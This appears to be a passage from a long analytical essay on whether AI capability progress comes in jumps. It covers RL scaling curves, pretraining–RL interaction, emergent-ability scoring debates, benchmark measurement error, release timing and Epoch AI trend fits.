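|---|---|
| One tenth of Cmid | 25% |
| About a third of Cmid | 34% |
| Cmid | 50% |
| About three times Cmid | 66% |
| Ten times Cmid | 75% |

A company that released a model at each of these five points would report gains of 9, 16, 16 and 9 percentage points. A company that released only the first and last models would report that its pass rate had tripled, which would look like a sudden jump even though the training curve has no break.

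In this example, the jump takes a hundred times as much RL compute, but a steeper curve needs far less. When B is 1, compute must grow 81-fold to take the model from 10% to 90% of its total gain. When B is 2, roughly the value for the team's best recipe, ninefold growth is enough. On a curve that steep, a tenfold increase, like the one between OpenAI's o1 and o3, would produce most of the total gain.

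For the longest run, the team fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict scores up to 100,000. The actual scores were close to the predictions. Three repeats of a shorter run gave ceilings within about 2 percentage points of each other, so chance had only a small effect.

They also trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses 17 billion parameters at a time. Its scores up to 16,000 GPU-hours again predicted its later scores, out to 45,000. Scout had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with a sixth as much RL compute. The comparison covers only two models, which differ in design as well as size, but the result is what one would expect if a better base model gains more from RL.

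The training recipe changed the curve too. In the team's early recipe, a more precise number format in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed the early gains but raised the ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs ended up worse in long ones. So if a company fixes a fault like the number format between two releases, the new model follows a different curve, and extending the old one would not have predicted the gain.

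### How far ahead the curve can predict

Doubling the compute is a modest test of a forecast. It also can't show which formula is right. Several groups have used a simpler one, in which every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points:

R(C) = R0 + b × log10(C / Cref)

Here R0 is the pass rate at a chosen reference amount of compute, Cref, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. This log-linear formula has no ceiling. Suppose a forecaster draws such a line through the middle of the curve in the worked example. At twice Cmid, the line and the S-curve both predict 60%. At ten times Cmid, the line predicts 84% and the S-curve predicts 75%. At a hundred times Cmid, the line predicts 119%, which is impossible for a pass rate, and the S-curve predicts 79%.

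In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two formulas on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After step 200, the copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other flattened out as the S-curve predicted.

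The forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute for mathematics and for the average across benchmarks. They were less reliable for coding and planning, where scores fluctuated more during training. Khatri and colleagues had tested their models mainly on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, where performance is easier to predict. Customers care about many other tasks, and a company may raise RL compute tenfold between releases, well beyond the range these experiments covered for language models.

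Longer forecasts have worked for agents that play games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues trained small networks on two video games and made good predictions for up to a hundred times as much compute. The predictions worked when the team rated agents by which one did better on the same game levels, much as chess ratings depend on who beats whom, but not when it used average game scores, which rose too unevenly. In one of the games, the best network size shrank for a while as compute grew. The team doubts that every RL task has a scaling law.

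Some learning is sudden on almost any scale. The clearest case is the programming puzzles that Sun and colleagues used, where a long stretch of near-total failure ended in abrupt success. A curve fitted to that stretch would not have predicted the success. To explain such plateaus, Huang and colleagues theorize that when a model trains on short and long problems together, practice on the short ones keeps improving the skills it needs for the long ones, even after its scores on the short ones have stopped rising. The scores don't show this progress until the model begins to solve the long problems, and then they rise quickly. An S-curve can therefore accurately describe the average over many tasks but fail to predict progress on a single task.

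### New abilities or more reliable ones

RL could produce a smooth curve by teaching the model to solve problems the base model couldn't, or only by making it more reliable on problems the base model could already solve sometimes. If RL only improves reliability, the base model limits which problems RL can help solve, and a large expansion of that range has to come from pretraining.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RL models with their base models by giving both many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The RL models did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32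 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version with 128 attempts each.

Reinforcement learning can make a model better when it gets one attempt at each problem but worse when it gets 128. For example, a base model might solve one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. RL raises the first rate to 90%, but the trained model relies so heavily on one approach that it never solves the second problem. Given 128 attempts at each, the base model will probably solve both problems, while the trained model will solve only the first.

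| | Score with 1 attempt | Score with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | 96% |
| After RL | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that during one training run, the score with one attempt rose from 26% to 43%, while the score with 256 attempts kept falling.

A model that guesses hundreds of times will sometimes hit the right number by luck, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. In one set of 25 such problems that the base model had answered correctly, it had produced at least one sound solution to 24. The results were similar for programming, where correct answers are hard to guess because a program has to pass every unit test.

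One reply is that the RL runs were too short. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 project in which Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and reported that it learned solution strategies the base model didn't have. The puzzle experiment is an even clearer counterexample, because the base model had solved no puzzles before RL. Sun and colleagues then tested how far this kind of learning carries over, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. RL helped models with harder versions of the problems and with combinations of skills they had practised separately, but they kept failing when a problem needed a quite different idea.

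*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) explains how both sides can be right. The researchers trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. They pretrained the models on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied RL on problems of various lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

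On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised the score with one attempt but not the score with 128 attempts. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised the score with 128 attempts on those problems and on longer ones by as much as 42%. So RL added abilities when the training problems were just beyond what pretraining had covered. Yue and colleagues had tested ordinary mathematics and programming, which are common in pretraining data.

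RL also needed the model to have learned some relevant material in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues rewrote their problems in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. RL couldn't teach the model to solve problems in the new setting when that setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but it worked well at 1%, even on the longest problems. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for larger models. When their retrieval and reasoning skills were weak after pretraining, further training could add those skills only if it ran for about as long as pretraining itself.

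The newest results mostly favour reliability over new abilities, at least for ordinary mathematics and science. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 publicly released RL models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. Yang split each gain into three parts:

- finishing an answer before the token limit
- getting the answer right more often after finishing
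- solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts

The last part never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Only the RL model solved 144 of the physics problems, and just 3.5% of those results held up when Yang repeated the attempts or read the solutions. If anything, the method should overcount new abilities, because it treats a problem as unsolvable after only eight failed attempts. However, all 20 starting models could already reason at length, so RL may have had less to add.

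Comparisons can also mislead when the models before and after RL are tested under different conditions. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), RL seemed to widen the range of problems a model could solve when the prompt stopped the pre-RL model from thinking first. When both could think for up to 16,000 tokens, their scores with hundreds of attempts were close, though RL still raised the score with one attempt by 7 points. That run lasted only 100 steps, so it is weak evidence about long training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for short training. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model could solve all 29 of the problems that RL had apparently taught it. Longer training added a modest amount of reasoning ability.

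Cheng and colleagues found that RL sometimes raised and sometimes lowered a model's score with 1,024 attempts. On a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised that score from 34% to 51%, and the score with one attempt from 4% to 10%. On several mathematics benchmarks, the score with 1,024 attempts fell. They also prove, in a simplified model, that RL can widen the range of solved problems without inventing any new strategy, because a strategy the model almost never used may become common enough to show up. This makes it hard to distinguish a new ability from a more reliable one, since a model that would succeed once in a million attempts can't, for practical purposes, do the task.

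Whether RL adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable matters less for forecasting than the intensity of the dispute suggests. Users rarely get 128 attempts and someone to pick the correct one, and errors compound over long tasks, so greater reliability alone could make a new release impressive. But if RL mostly improves what the base model can nearly do, gains from pretraining and RL should reinforce each other.

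### Changing the base model and RL together

Some experiments test this directly. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gave the same RL in mathematics to seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They measured the error rate, the share of test problems a model gets wrong. For each model size N it followed

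error rate = a(N) × C^(−k(N))

where C is RL compute, a(N) depends on how good the model is to begin with, and k(N) is its learning efficiency. Larger models started out better and also had a higher k, so each tenfold increase in RL compute removed a larger share of their remaining errors.

The gains from size did not explode. The team found that k follows

k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0 / N)

which rises towards a limit, Kmax. A model of size N0 has half the maximum efficiency, one three times as large has three quarters of it, and one nine times as large has 90%. In these experiments the improvement slowed noticeably beyond 32 billion parameters. At first the 32-billion-parameter model even did better than the 72-billion one for the same compute, because a smaller model gets through more training steps. The formula, fitted only to the smaller models, predicted how quickly the 72-billion-parameter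 model would learn. The same form also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

Whether such gains add or multiply depends partly on how they are measured. Suppose a small model gets 60% of problems wrong and has a k of 0.1, while a large one gets 40% wrong and has a k of 0.15. Ten times as much RL compute lowers the small model's error rate to 48% and the large model's to 28%. Both gain about 12 percentage points, so the two improvements add when measured in points. But RL removes 21% of the small model's errors and 29% of the large model's, so the large model gains more proportionally.

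*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* varied pretraining more thoroughly, by using chess. The models first learned to predict moves in human games, then practised writing out possible continuations, and finally had RL on puzzles where a solution counted only if every move was correct. The main comparison covers 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, each with its own RL run. A single formula fits them:

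score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log10 C − log10 Cref)

L is the base model's prediction error on human games not in its training data, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens and C is RL compute. The first term, f(L), is the score at a fixed amount of RL compute, Cref, and is higher when L is lower. The second term is the change in score from using more or less RL compute than Cref. If g were the same for every model, the gains from pretraining and RL would be additive.

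The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, g, depends on the base model. Ten times as many pretraining tokens raised g by between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points across several versions of the fit, and ten times as many parameters raised it by about 1 point. For example, a base model that gains 5 points from each tenfold increase in RL compute would gain 15 points from a thousandfold increase. With ten times as much pretraining data, the same model would start from a higher score and gain about 6.7 points from each tenfold increase, or 20 points in all. The combined gain from more data and more RL compute would therefore be 5 points larger than the sum of the separate gains.

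For the smallest models in the main comparison, which had 20 million parameters, the RL runs were long enough to also estimate a ceiling. It ranged from 12% to 47% and was higher for models with better pretraining, so some of the benefit of pretraining would not show up in a short RL run. The researchers also trained a 1-billion-parameter model on mathematical text, saved copies at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, and gave 14 of these copies the same RL. Again, the copies with more pretraining improved faster during RL and scored higher after it.

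More RL raised the chess models' scores with one attempt but did little for their scores with 16 attempts, except in the smallest models. More pretraining often improved the 16-attempt scores. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that the model had previously had less than a 5% chance of choosing, and sometimes made the model more confident in wrong moves. This fits the view that pretraining widens the range of possible solutions and RL mainly helps the model choose better among them, though RL also discovers some solutions.

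An S-curve is steepest in the middle, so a better base model may seem to learn faster because it has left the flat beginning of the curve, not because pretraining has made RL work better. The chess results show this effect at the other end of the curve, where the strongest models soon got close to their ceiling on the easiest puzzles and their gains shrank. The researchers therefore used harder puzzles for the main formula, since most models were still in the middle of the curve on those.

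These experiments support a positive interaction between base models and RL. A better base model usually gains more from the same RL, and in the chess experiments the combined gain, measured in percentage points, was larger than the sum of the separate gains. But the interaction was moderate and changed smoothly with model size and data. A company that scaled both the base model and RL could expect results somewhat better than a forecast that added the two gains. To get a sudden jump, it would need an unusually large increase in both or a task with a sharp threshold.

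### How much RL compute a gain costs

Toby Ord reached a much less favourable estimate from charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1 in 2024. The charts plotted the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition against RL compute and against inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. A roughly hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a roughly hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

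The RL line was therefore about half as steep. Ord concluded that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute as inference for the same gain, so a tenfold increase in RL helps about as much as a threefold increase in inference, and matching a hundredfold increase in inference takes a 10,000-fold increase in RL. A chart from the launch of o3 showed a similar trend, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

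Ord then estimated how much RL compute it would take to match the improvement from one generation of GPT to the next, which used to come from about a hundred times as much pretraining compute. According to published estimates, the same improvement takes about a thousand times as much inference compute, so by his rule it would take a million times as much RL compute.

This was affordable at first because RL cost little compared with pretraining. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, ten times as much RL raises the total bill by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point, and that RL might give one more good jump in reasoning before it became too expensive to scale much further.

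The arithmetic is sound, but the evidence for the exchange rate is weak. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and both main charts use versions of the same mathematics competition. Ord also checked the rule on other benchmarks, where o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 for the same score. That result fits the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it did.

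The effects of RL and inference are also hard to separate. As Ord points out, RL trained models to make good use of a long chain of thought. If the model couldn't have used a hundred times as much inference without RL, then RL is partly responsible for the steeper line.

The experiments that varied the base model are a more serious objection to Ord's rule, which gives RL compute one fixed value. Tan and colleagues found that this value rises with model size, and in the chess experiments it rose with the amount of pretraining. OpenAI reportedly used the same base model for o1 and o3, so the charts can't show how much RL would add to a much better one. The training recipe matters too. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling by 9 points by changing a number format. Ord's estimate is therefore a reasonable guide when a company only increases RL compute, but a poor one when a release also changes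 the base model and the training methods.

### Distance from a flagship model

The largest run in any of these language-model experiments used 100,000 GPU-hours. xAI trained Grok 4 on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, which uses that many GPU-hours in thirty minutes. The comparison is rough because the chips differ, but no plausible correction would close the gap. The chess models had at most 1 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues' models had 100 million.

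The tasks were also narrow, mostly mathematics problems, chess puzzles or short programs, where a computer can check an answer immediately. Skill at these doesn't always transfer to other tasks. The models that Tan and colleagues trained on mathematics barely improved at programming or science questions, and the larger ones got worse at a logic puzzle. Companies now train flagship models on long software tasks with many steps and tools, a kind of RL that Khatri and colleagues list as future work.

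It is therefore uncertain whether the smooth interaction between pretraining and RL continues at the scale of flagship models. The chess experiments give some idea of how prediction errors grow with model size. When the researchers left out one model size and predicted its performance from the others, the typical error was between 1 and 2 percentage points for the three smaller sizes. It was about 5 points for the largest model, which has 680 million parameters and is only a little more than three times the size of the next largest.

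## How scoring and release timing can create or hide a jump

Outsiders can't run controlled experiments on a flagship model, so they judge progress from release dates and test scores. The way a test awards marks, or the timing of a company's releases, can make a steady gain look sudden or a sudden gain look steady.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about scoring since 2022, when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) listed dozens of abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. Wei, Tay and colleagues called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice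 exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less did no better than guessing, while some with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better. If abilities arrive like this, a much larger base model might gain several at once that its predecessors showed no sign of.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the sharp rises came from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model is given a sum with a five-digit answer and earns a mark only if every digit is right. Errors compound as they do over the steps of a long task, so if each digit is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p⁵. Here are five invented models, each with per-digit accuracy 15 percentage points higher than the last.

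| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3.25 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 65% | 1.75 | 12% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 77% |

The number of wrong digits falls by the same amount with each step, but the share of fully correct answers rises by less than 3 percentage points at the first step and by about 45 at the last. A short test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, the weakest model would more likely than not score zero and seem to have no ability.

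Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by counting the errors in each, the sudden rise became a steady one. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. They also produced an emergent ability on purpose by giving image-compression networks credit only when the error in the reconstructed image fell below a cut-off.

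Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this argument. On six tasks, they found that prediction error was already falling in models that still scored close to chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit could at best partly explain emergence, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to reward. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring gives no partial credit either. LaMDA's jumps on such tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which depends on how much probability a model gives to the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported emergent abilities were artefacts, but not that emergent abilities are impossible.

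### Jumps that better scoring doesn't remove

Some thresholds remain when the scoring changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of different sizes and compared their test scores with their prediction error in pretraining. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the error fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and school mathematics problems in two languages, models did no better than chance until the error fell to about 2.2. On the two exams, the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer. Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so this was a slope change rather than a level jump, but a forecaster who had seen only the flat part would still have missed it.

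*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, criticises the statistical test that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for emergence across BIG-Bench. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models would fall below the test's threshold for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump.

Predicting multiple-choice scores has also turned out to be harder than the 2023 paper suggested. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely a model's result on each question follows its training compute. On one set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the result was the probability of the right answer among all possible text. The share fell to 40% when the result was its probability among only the listed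 options. To choose correctly, a model has to prefer the right option to a few particular wrong ones, whose probabilities also shift as models grow, and using the Brier score didn't solve this problem.

Performance can be hard to predict even when it doesn't jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. Some of the other 28 improved suddenly, but others were too noisy to predict, had no trend or got worse with scale. Better measures can make performance easier to predict. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier project, DataDecide, in which scores based on probabilities made five well-known benchmarks more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the target compute.

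Luck can also produce a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training hundreds of times, changing only the random starting point. At many sizes, some models learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others failed, with few in between. The two groups remained under a continuous score. As models grew, the share of successes rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

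Suppose a model's chance of learning a skill is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing sizes. A company that trains one model of each size might easily see the two smaller models fail and the two larger ones succeed, and conclude that the third size is the threshold. With different luck, it would have placed the threshold at the second or fourth size. Companies can't afford to train a flagship model hundreds of times, so they can't tell how much a particular result depended on luck.

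*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces some of these abrupt gains to changes in attention, the part of a language model that determines which earlier words affect the next one. In models of up to 410 million parameters, the ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared suddenly, at a random point in training, as the model learned to attend to the right earlier words. Larger models tended to change earlier. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the change, that version could do most of the task too, so the jump reflected a real change inside the model.

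The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all. The jumps it doesn't explain mostly involve a single skill in a small model, and all of them come from training on text, not from large-scale RL. They make a sudden gain in one skill plausible, but a jump in overall capability would need many such gains at once.

All-or-nothing scoring measures usefulness fairly well. An accountant, for example, has no use for a total with one wrong digit. But it is a poor basis for forecasting, because the scores stay near zero while the model is improving.

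### Scores near 0% and 100%

Gains near a benchmark's floor or ceiling look smaller than they are. Comparing odds, the number of successes for each failure, shows this. In this example, each new model has about a hundred times the odds of the one before.

| Model | Successes per failure | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% | |
| B | 1 to 99 | 1% | 1 |
| C | 1 to 1 | 50% | 49 |
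| D | 99 to 1 | 99% | 49 |
| E | 9,999 to 1 | 99.99% | 1 |

The step from A to B is important for RL, but it might not show up at all on a test of 100 questions. The step from B to C would be widely reported. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that progress accelerated sharply with C and stopped after D.

A benchmark's score ceiling can also hide a real jump. If the answer key is wrong for 2 questions in 100, a model that answers everything correctly scores 98%. A release that cuts the true error rate from 1% to 0.01% would barely change the score.

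### Whether an index has equal steps

Composite indexes such as the ECI avoid the floor and ceiling by linking many benchmarks, but the size of their units depends on assumptions. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, and points out that the intervals come from the shape of the curve that converts scores to capability. Suppose three models score 50%, 88% and 98% on the same benchmark. With the logistic curve in Epoch AI's formula, the two capability gains between them are almost equal. With a similar S-shaped curve based on the normal distribution, the second gain is a quarter smaller than the first. Both curves are reasonable, and they may fit the data about equally well.

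Lewis's more serious objection is that a change in the benchmarks can look like a change in the models. People design new tests to separate the models of the day, and many of the tests added since 2024 cover mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models practise most. By his calculation, the newer benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones, so the same gain in ability moves their scores further. The index estimates each benchmark's steepness and should correct for this, but the correction relies on every benchmark following the same shape of curve. Lewis suspects that the change in benchmarks explains some of the apparent acceleration in 2024, and that METR's time horizon has a similar fault where its very short tasks give way to longer ones.

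Indexes are still defensible, because the alternative is single benchmarks, whose units are no more equal and on which models soon reach the maximum score. The choice of curve also makes little difference to the long-run trend, as Lewis accepts. ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a chart of ranks looks much the same.

The order of scores is also enough to measure a lead in hindsight. The hypothetical model that scored 116 is nine months early no matter how the scale is stretched, because stretching doesn't change when each trend reaches that score. The spacing between scores matters only while the old trend hasn't reached the new score, and even then a smoothly distorted scale is nearly even over a short range. Comparing a new model's gain with those of the last few releases is therefore safer than comparing progress in 2026 with progress in 2023.

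None of this helps if the benchmarks change just as the new model is released. The best check is to recalculate the index using only the old benchmarks, provided the new model hasn't reached the maximum score on them.

### How little one estimate can settle

Measurement error would remain even with a perfect scale. In November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, the highest it had published. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is more than eleven times the lower, a difference of about three and a half doublings, or 21 months of progress if horizons double every six months.

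The interval therefore meant that Opus 4.5 could have been slightly worse than OpenAI's GPT-5 from August, roughly on trend, or more than a year ahead of the central estimate. Even allowing for errors that METR's estimates share, this estimate couldn't show whether Opus 4.5 was a jump.

The interval was so wide mainly because METR had few long tasks. To calculate it, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its tasks and re-estimated the horizon. With only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, the result depended heavily on which of them a sample included. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR thought the upper limit was probably noise from limited data. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of long ones from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The estimate rose only to about 5 hours 20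 minutes, and the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR still called such intervals very wide, and it ran short of long tasks again when it measured Claude Mythos Preview.

The required success rate also affects whether Opus 4.5 looks like a jump. Its time horizon was a record at a 50% success rate, but The Decoder noted that at 80% it was just 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

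Part of this contrast comes from the curve METR fits. When a model fails a few very easy tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon, the headline number. For recent models, METR found that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both limits applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be about 3 hours 8 minutes and its 80% horizon about 54 minutes.

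### When a company releases a model

Suppose a company's best internal model improves by 1 point a month. If the company releases a model every three months, each is 3 points better than the last. If it skips two releases, the next model is 9 points better and looks like a leap, though the rate of progress hasn't changed. Plotting scores against release dates makes this clear, because the new model falls on the same line as the earlier ones.

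A company can also hide a real jump by spreading it across several releases. Suppose a new training method adds 12 points at once, but the company doesn't have enough chips to offer the full model. It sells a small version first and three larger ones over the following nine months, with each release adding 3 of the 12 points. Outsiders would see about a year of somewhat faster progress instead of a jump.

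Dates don't always solve the problem, because a model can have several. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it could find and exploit security flaws. In June it released Claude Fable 5, which Simon Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, describes as a "defanged Mythos" that blocks security work. Three days after its release, US export controls made Fable 5 unavailable until 1 July. Suppose a model is four months ahead of the trend when it is announced in April. Dating it by a June release would reduce its measured lead to about two months, and dating it by 1 July would reduce it to little more than a month. A chart of announced models and a chart of publicly available models can therefore show different leads for the same technology.

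Evaluators also add delays and gaps. METR warns that it may not measure a model until some time after release and may skip some models. If it skips one, the progress from two releases will look like a single jump. Comparing models by the date they finished training would be best, but companies rarely publish that date.

### When a model becomes worth using

People may also notice a jump because a steady improvement has crossed the point where a model is worth using. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest mathematical form of this, for tests with a pass mark. A hidden score z rises smoothly with scale s, but an observer sees only whether it exceeds a threshold τ:

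z = a × log(s) + b

result = 1 if z > τ, otherwise 0

The result jumps from 0 to 1 although z never jumps. Usefulness often changes in the same way. Suppose a programming job takes an hour by hand. Explaining it to a model and checking the result takes 30 minutes, and if the model fails, the programmer still has to do the whole job. Using a model that succeeds 45% of the time adds an average of 3 minutes per job, while using one that succeeds 55% of the time saves an average of 3 minutes. This small improvement would take a programmer who cares only about time from never using the model to always using it.

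Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, describes three such changes, which he calls inflection points, between November 2025 and November 2026. Before Opus 4.5, he had to correct Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, so often that it didn't clearly save him time. With Opus 4.5, the first result was generally right. Models such as Fable 5 came in the summer and could solve a problem by brute force if he gave them a goal and the right tools. He later gave two models of this kind access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres.

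The third change came in September and October, when models became good at 3D modelling and game design. In September he was telling audiences that making a game fun was still a job for people. Then he asked Claude Opus 5.5 to make one of his games much more fun, and it did so after 12 hours of testing and rebalancing.

Testimony like this covers things that benchmarks miss. Few tests measure whether a game is fun, and none of the scores above would show that a professional had stopped typing most of his code by hand. Willison also judged the models on his own unfinished work, with its vague requests and odd obstacles, whereas benchmark tasks need a clear way to score them. His account of Opus 4.5 describes a gain in reliability that METR's 80% horizon did not show. His tasks may have differed from METR's, or METR's curve may have understated the gain.

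But Willison can't say how large any of the gains were. One person's experience also depends on the software around the model and on how much practice he has had with it. He notes that the Christmas holidays gave many developers time to try the new tools. OpenAI's models had a similar effect on him in the same month as Opus 4.5, as one would expect if the whole industry was improving steadily and two companies reached the point of usefulness together. Three inflection points in a year could be either three jumps or fast, steady progress past three thresholds.

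He is also better at recognising an inflection point afterwards than at the time. He calls Opus 4.5 consequential "with hindsight", a year after its release. On 24 November 2026, after a few weeks with Claude Fable 5.2, he was still trying to decide whether it was another inflection point or an incremental improvement, although it had helped him finish work he had put off for years.

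## Industry-wide trends before and after reasoning models

The industry record, which is the best score any company's model had reached by a given date, is a better guide to the rate of progress than impressions of individual models. A few years of records can show whether the rate has changed.

### A bend in early 2024

Epoch AI traced this record on the ECI through 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. It fitted two straight lines to those 17 scores, trying 5,000 dates as the point where the lines meet. The best fit had them meeting on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, almost twice as fast.

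A line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one because it is more flexible. Epoch AI allowed for this by comparing the two lines on two standard statistics that penalise extra flexibility, and the bent line still scored better on both. It then resampled the data 2,000 times, so that some models counted more than once and others not at all. The bent line scored better in 90% of these samples on the statistic with the smaller penalty and in about 80% on the one with the larger penalty.

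A change in the rate is therefore likely, but 17 scores are too few to estimate its size or date precisely. The 90% range for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the range for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. The method also can't detect a jump in level, because its two lines have to meet. It would have fitted a one-month leap in the record as a steeper slope. Epoch AI also hadn't yet compared the two-line fit with a curve that speeds up gradually.

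### Eight curves, tested on later models

Epoch AI dealt with both problems in its April 2026 report. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | What it implies about progress |
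|---|---|
| One straight line | The rate never changes |
| Two separate lines | Reasoning models and other models each have their own level and rate |
| A line with at most one bend | The rate may change once, at a date the fit chooses |
| Log-augmented line | The rate keeps rising, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | The rate rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | The rate rises at a pace the fit chooses |
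| Exponential | The rate rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | The score heads for infinity at a fixed date |

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted results for models left out of the fit. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and compared the curve's predictions with later scores. It then added one data point at a time, refitting the curves and repeating the comparison until it ran out of data. The main measure was the average error over the next six months, a period Epoch AI had chosen in advance. This test doesn't automatically favor more flexible curves, because a curve that fits every small fluctuation in past scores predicts later ones badly.

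The two separate lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models had a one-off gain over other models and then improved two to three times as fast. Because the lines didn't have to meet, the fit could have shown a jump without a change in slope, or the reverse, but it showed both.

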